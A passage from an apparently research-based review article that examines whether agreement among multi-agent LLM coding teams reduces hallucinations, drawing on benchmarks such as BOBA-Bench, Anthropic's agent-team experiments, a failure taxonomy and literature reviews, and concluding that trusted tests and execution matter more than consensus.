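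Adding the team to the debugger raised the HumanEval average by 0.96 points, which was not statistically significant. Gemini 1.0 Pro's score rose from 29.3% to 47.5%, while the average for the other 18 models did not change. The debugger could make ten repair attempts on its own but only four after the team, so the comparison slightly favours the debugger alone.

The debugger's visible tests were also an oracle because their expected results came from the benchmark. Ashrafi and colleagues therefore show that running code against trusted tests helped more than their particular team of agents did. They did not test voting or a team whose agents wrote separate programs.

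### Reviewing code without the answers

Short exercises may not show how well review works in real projects, where new code must also fit existing code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) introduced BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each agent works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check its work on every request, but the agent never learns the results.

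The ten agents, which included ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time. But their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of the chains. Much of this drop would occur even if the requests didn't affect one another, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each request has only a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row. The agents actually got through 39% of the chains without a single failure. The 51% figure is higher because they sometimes repaired earlier mistakes.

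However, undetected mistakes make later work harder. The same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an undetected mistake than on the developers' own code. An agent's earlier code that had passed the hidden tests was almost as good a base as code written by people.

The agents also tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on 16% of the 280 chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of chains in each group would have been less than one. Voting among the ten results could not have produced a correct result for the chains on which every agent failed.

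Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether the models could recognise mistakes. Each model reviewed equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, written by all ten models, and could write and run its own tests. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong solutions. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct solutions.

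The reviewers could run code, but their tests seldom distinguished a correct solution from an incorrect one. Although the tests ran in 94% to 98% of reviews, even the best reviewer's tests passed the correct solution and failed the incorrect one in only 13% of pairs. The task was hard because an agent had already checked every solution before submitting it, so most of the easily found mistakes were probably gone.

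Using a different model as the reviewer did not clearly help either. The GPT models were stricter with other models' code than with their own, but not much better at judging it. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions and only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong solutions, but they also rejected far more of the other models' correct solutions.

BOBA-Bench tests agents one at a time, so it doesn't measure how a panel would perform, which would depend on the panel's voting rule. On average, the seven lenient reviewers accepted about 90% of wrong solutions and rejected about 3% of correct ones. If five such reviewers made independent errors, a majority vote would accept 99% of wrong solutions, more than a single reviewer would. Requiring all five to approve would accept 59% of wrong solutions and reject 14% of correct ones. Real reviewers would probably share many errors, so requiring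 unanimity would catch fewer wrong solutions than this.

Outside feedback was more useful. In another experiment, after each failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work. This raised the average rate of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, and the repairs sometimes broke other parts of the code. Restarting the agent without the message did not help.

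More detailed feedback helped further. One round of naming the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of reporting only that the work was wrong. Occasional false alarms did little harm. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the completion rate by at most two percentage points.

### How much of the gain comes from agreement

Two of these studies separate the effect of agents reading one another's work from the effect of running the code. In the study by Ashrafi and colleagues, the team without the debugger achieved 8% of the full system's gain on HumanEval. In AgentCoder, a programmer that could read the designer's tests but not run them achieved 16% of the full gain on HumanEval and 34% on MBPP. Most of the improvement in both systems therefore required running the code.

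The effect of agreement is hard to separate from the effect of running the code. AgentCoder's largest gain came from running tests that another agent had written, so it needed both execution and a second agent. Checking whether programs agree in their behaviour also requires running them. Agreement checked this way can be useful even when one model writes all the programs and tests. CodeT used it to raise accuracy by 18.8 percentage points without an oracle to supply the correct answers.

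An oracle matters more when the agents share a mistake. In the leap-year example, one trusted result for 1900 would expose the error. The message in BOBA-Bench was also based on trusted results, since it came from hidden tests that the developers' own code had passed. DebateCoder and the debugger relied on trusted tests too, so their gains should not be attributed to consensus alone.

The need for an oracle also depends on the kind of hallucination. Running the code or looking up a package can reveal an invented name, but neither can show that a program solves the wrong problem. Agreement among agents can help most with that second kind of error, as it did in CANDOR's panel, but only if the agents don't all misunderstand the task in the same way.

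None of these studies compares a panel with a single agent that has the same tests, code runner and computing budget. McAndrews came closest, using very small models, and found that a second model added nothing once the first was given the error messages from its own code.

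## Evidence from agent teams at work and from literature reviews

Most of the experiments described so far used short tasks with a known right answer. Agents also work in teams on large projects, where observers can see failures that a short task would not reveal, such as two agents changing the same file in incompatible ways. These observations seldom show whether agreement helps, because observers rarely give the same project to a single agent with the same budget, and without a known right answer they can't count the wrong programs that a team accepts.

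### A group of agents that searched for bugs

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran on groups of its own agents. In one, 45 agents with the same instructions searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities and could talk on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid.

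Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code. The table shows the results with Claude Mythos Preview. The last row follows from the other two.

| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents could search anywhere, and roughly half of their findings came from outside the core directories assigned to the independent agents. Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per vulnerability within those directories. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from choosing where to look. The agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The model mattered too, since a coordinated group running on Claude Opus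 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

The two methods had only 12 of 275 vulnerabilities in common, so a rule that accepted only shared findings would have rejected the other 263. The small overlap doesn't suggest that those 263 were false, because the agents had looked in different places and a search for bugs has many right answers.

Peer review could still have removed false findings, but Anthropic does not report how many findings the agents and the arbiter rejected, how many they wrongly accepted, or what the group would have found without peer review. The arbiter was also a language model, and language model reviewers in BOBA-Bench did barely better than guessing. The experiment is good evidence that agents can divide a search, but not that their agreement makes the findings more reliable.

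### Building a game in a shared codebase

Agents that build one program together depend on one another's work, unlike agents that search for bugs. Anthropic asked groups of agents to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each group worked for 12 hours with a forum and a shared code repository. The experiment covered five models and groups of 10 to 80 agents.

Agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests, which take effect once somebody merges them. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but the agents merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

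Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while doing substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

All the games were poor. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and their interfaces were hard to understand. A merged change is one the team has accepted, so these results show a team can accept most of its members' work and still produce a bad program. They don't show whether a single agent would have done better, because even the smallest group had 10 agents.

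An early version of the experiment gives more direct evidence on the claim that agents seldom invent the same thing. Thirty agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) `mvp-game-loop`. Two agents picked at random therefore had a 35% chance of both having chosen that name. Branch names have no right answer, so correctness can't explain the match. The coincidence was harmless here, but the same tendency could lead agents to invent the same function or package.

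In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to work together and each build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different information and won't all be Claude models.

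### When only one agent knows the deciding fact

Suppose four agents must choose between two libraries. All four know that library A is faster, but only one has read the file showing that A doesn't work with the customer's database. The team will choose correctly only if that agent mentions the problem and the others give it enough weight.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions about hiring, investment and property. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In 400 trials per model, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. A random choice would have been right half the time, although some of the groups' failures may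 have been two-to-two ties.

This experiment had a known right answer and a single agent for comparison. When one agent had all the facts, it was right nearly every time. So the models could reason correctly from the evidence but failed to combine it through discussion. This fits Tran and Kiela's argument that messages between agents can lose information but cannot add any. But on a large project, the relevant files may be too long for one agent to read, so several agents may have to divide the information.

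The agents in the earlier debate experiments often adopted the majority's answer. Here, even agents that reasoned well from the information they had would have started out in agreement, because their shared evidence was misleading. Using different models would not remove that cause of error. In the library example, running the program against the customer's database would reveal the problem even if the agent with information about it did not share it.

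According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that "consensus is not necessarily evidence", but the models did not tend to act on this without being told to.

### How agent teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected more than 1,600 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Not all of the systems wrote code.

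Human experts first analysed 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure. To check that the categories were clear, several people labelled the same traces separately. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After comparing a language model's labels with human ones, the researchers used the model to label the full collection.

| Group of failures | Examples | Share of failures |
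|---|---|---:|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task description or repeats a finished step | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification | 32.3% |
| Verification | The team skips a check or carries it out incorrectly | 23.5% |

Other breakdowns in the same study give somewhat different shares. All the figures are shares of the failures that occurred, so they don't mean that poor verification caused 23.5% of tasks to fail.

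Verification failures matter most for the claim about agreement because they can lead a team to accept a wrong result. A single agent can also skip a check, so a team isn't necessarily worse in this respect. Misalignment, which accounts for nearly a third of the failures, arises mainly from dividing the work, since an agent working alone has no other agent to ignore. The labels don't measure how often a single agent would have succeeded on the same tasks, but Cemri and Pan note that multi-agent systems often gain very little on popular benchmarks.

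The study is also old for this field. It first appeared in March 2025, and many of its traces came from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Teamwork can change quickly between models, so the shares could be quite different today. In Anthropic's game experiment, for example, Sonnet 4.6 merged few of its changes, while Sonnet 5 merged most of them.

They may also differ in teams with a different structure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the Berkeley categories came from systems whose agents shared a workspace and a central coordinator. When each agent keeps its own private information, some of those failures, such as losing the conversation history, no longer arise. Others, including failing to ask for clarification, become more serious, and new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

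### What a company reports about its own agents

Companies can observe agents on larger projects than most researchers can afford. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor.

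This is strong evidence that a team of agents can produce a large working program. But Carlini did not give a single agent the same budget, so the result doesn't show how much using a team helped. The agents could also check their work without relying on agreement. When they began compiling Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as an oracle. GCC compiled most of the kernel and the new compiler compiled the rest, so if the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the new compiler's part.

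In Anthropic's internal test of a system for researching questions, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. The task was to find information, not to write code, and several agents searching at once can read more sources than one. The gain is therefore little evidence of whether agreement removes errors.

Anthropic's advice to its customers is more cautious. *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) states that single agents handle most business tasks effectively and recommends teams only for some situations. *Building effective human-agent teams* describes Claude agents that write code and review changes in Anthropic's codebase. People set the goals and review the output, so the agents' approval is not the final check.

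A company that tracks its reviewing agents closely may still not know how many faults they miss. Suppose a panel of agents reviews 1,000 code changes and rejects 50, and developers confirm faults in 45 of those. One in ten rejections was a false alarm. But unless someone examines the 950 approved changes, the company can't tell whether they contain 5 faults or 500. To find out whether the panel was worth its cost, the company would also have to give the same changes to a single reviewer.

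### How often studies assert the claim and how often they measure it

Literature reviews can show whether the wider field has better evidence. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 sources, including 74 peer-reviewed studies and 40 other items such as company blogs and technical reports. Its counts give a rough idea of what this literature covers.

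| What the source does | Number out of 114 |
|---|---:|
| Gives a reason for using agents | 29 |
| Names collaboration within a team as a reason | 6 |
| Evaluates its agents on a benchmark | 52 |
| Names hallucination as a challenge | 10 |
| Proposes a remedy for hallucination | 2 |

Hallucination was the most common problem with correctness and reliability in these sources, but few of them proposed a remedy. Those that did proposed human feedback, feedback controls, systematic error checks and automated verification tools, but not voting. Where the review mentions reduced hallucination as a benefit of using agents, it attributes this to external tools, not to agreement among the agents.

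Rasheed and colleagues conclude in their review that multi-agent systems perform better than single agents. Twelve of the reviewed sources gave better performance as a reason for using agents, but these stated reasons are not controlled comparisons. The review has no category for agreement or voting, so we can't tell from it exactly how many sources claim that consensus filters out hallucinations.

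The measurements are also narrow. HumanEval was the most common benchmark, used in 29 sources, while only six used the full SWE-bench, which contains real bug reports. None of the five metrics listed in the review measures how often models hallucinate. The list may be incomplete, because it records pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests, in only five sources. Researchers normally score HumanEval this way, so many more sources probably used it. Pass@*k* scores don't separate invented functions from logic errors, or the effect of agreement from the effect of extra attempts.

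The 2025 review by Gao and colleagues states more directly that collaboration among agents can effectively reduce hallucination. It covers 60 papers, 36 of them about code. To support the claim, it cites GameGPT, which automates video game development, and GameVLM, which plans tasks for robots, but it gives no figures for either. The review also describes a method for detecting how hallucinations spread and grow as agents communicate.

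Gao and colleagues point out that common measures of similarity between programs were not designed to detect hallucination. They describe two measures designed to detect it in calls to an API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. The micro hallucination number is the average number of invented elements per call, and the macro hallucination rate is the share of calls that contain at least one invented element.

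Suppose an agent writes ten calls. One uses an invented function with an invented parameter, another gives a real function an invented parameter, and the rest are valid. The micro hallucination number is 3/10 = 0.3, and the macro hallucination rate is 2/10 = 0.2. Researchers could test the claim directly for invented names by computing both measures for a single agent and for a team on the same tasks. Neither measure would detect the error in the leap-year function that omits the rule about centuries.

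Reviews may also give a favourable picture because of the papers they include. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selected 100 papers from 447 candidates, keeping those that introduced new techniques and excluding empirical surveys. Researchers who introduce a system usually evaluate it themselves, and the earlier comparisons of MetaGPT and ChatDev showed how much the result can depend on who designs the test.

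Dong and colleagues nevertheless warn that code written by agents often contains logic errors, performance problems or security flaws that are hard to cover with unit tests, so developers have to find and fix them. A team of agents can therefore score well on a benchmark such as HumanEval and still leave many of the errors that matter in a real project.
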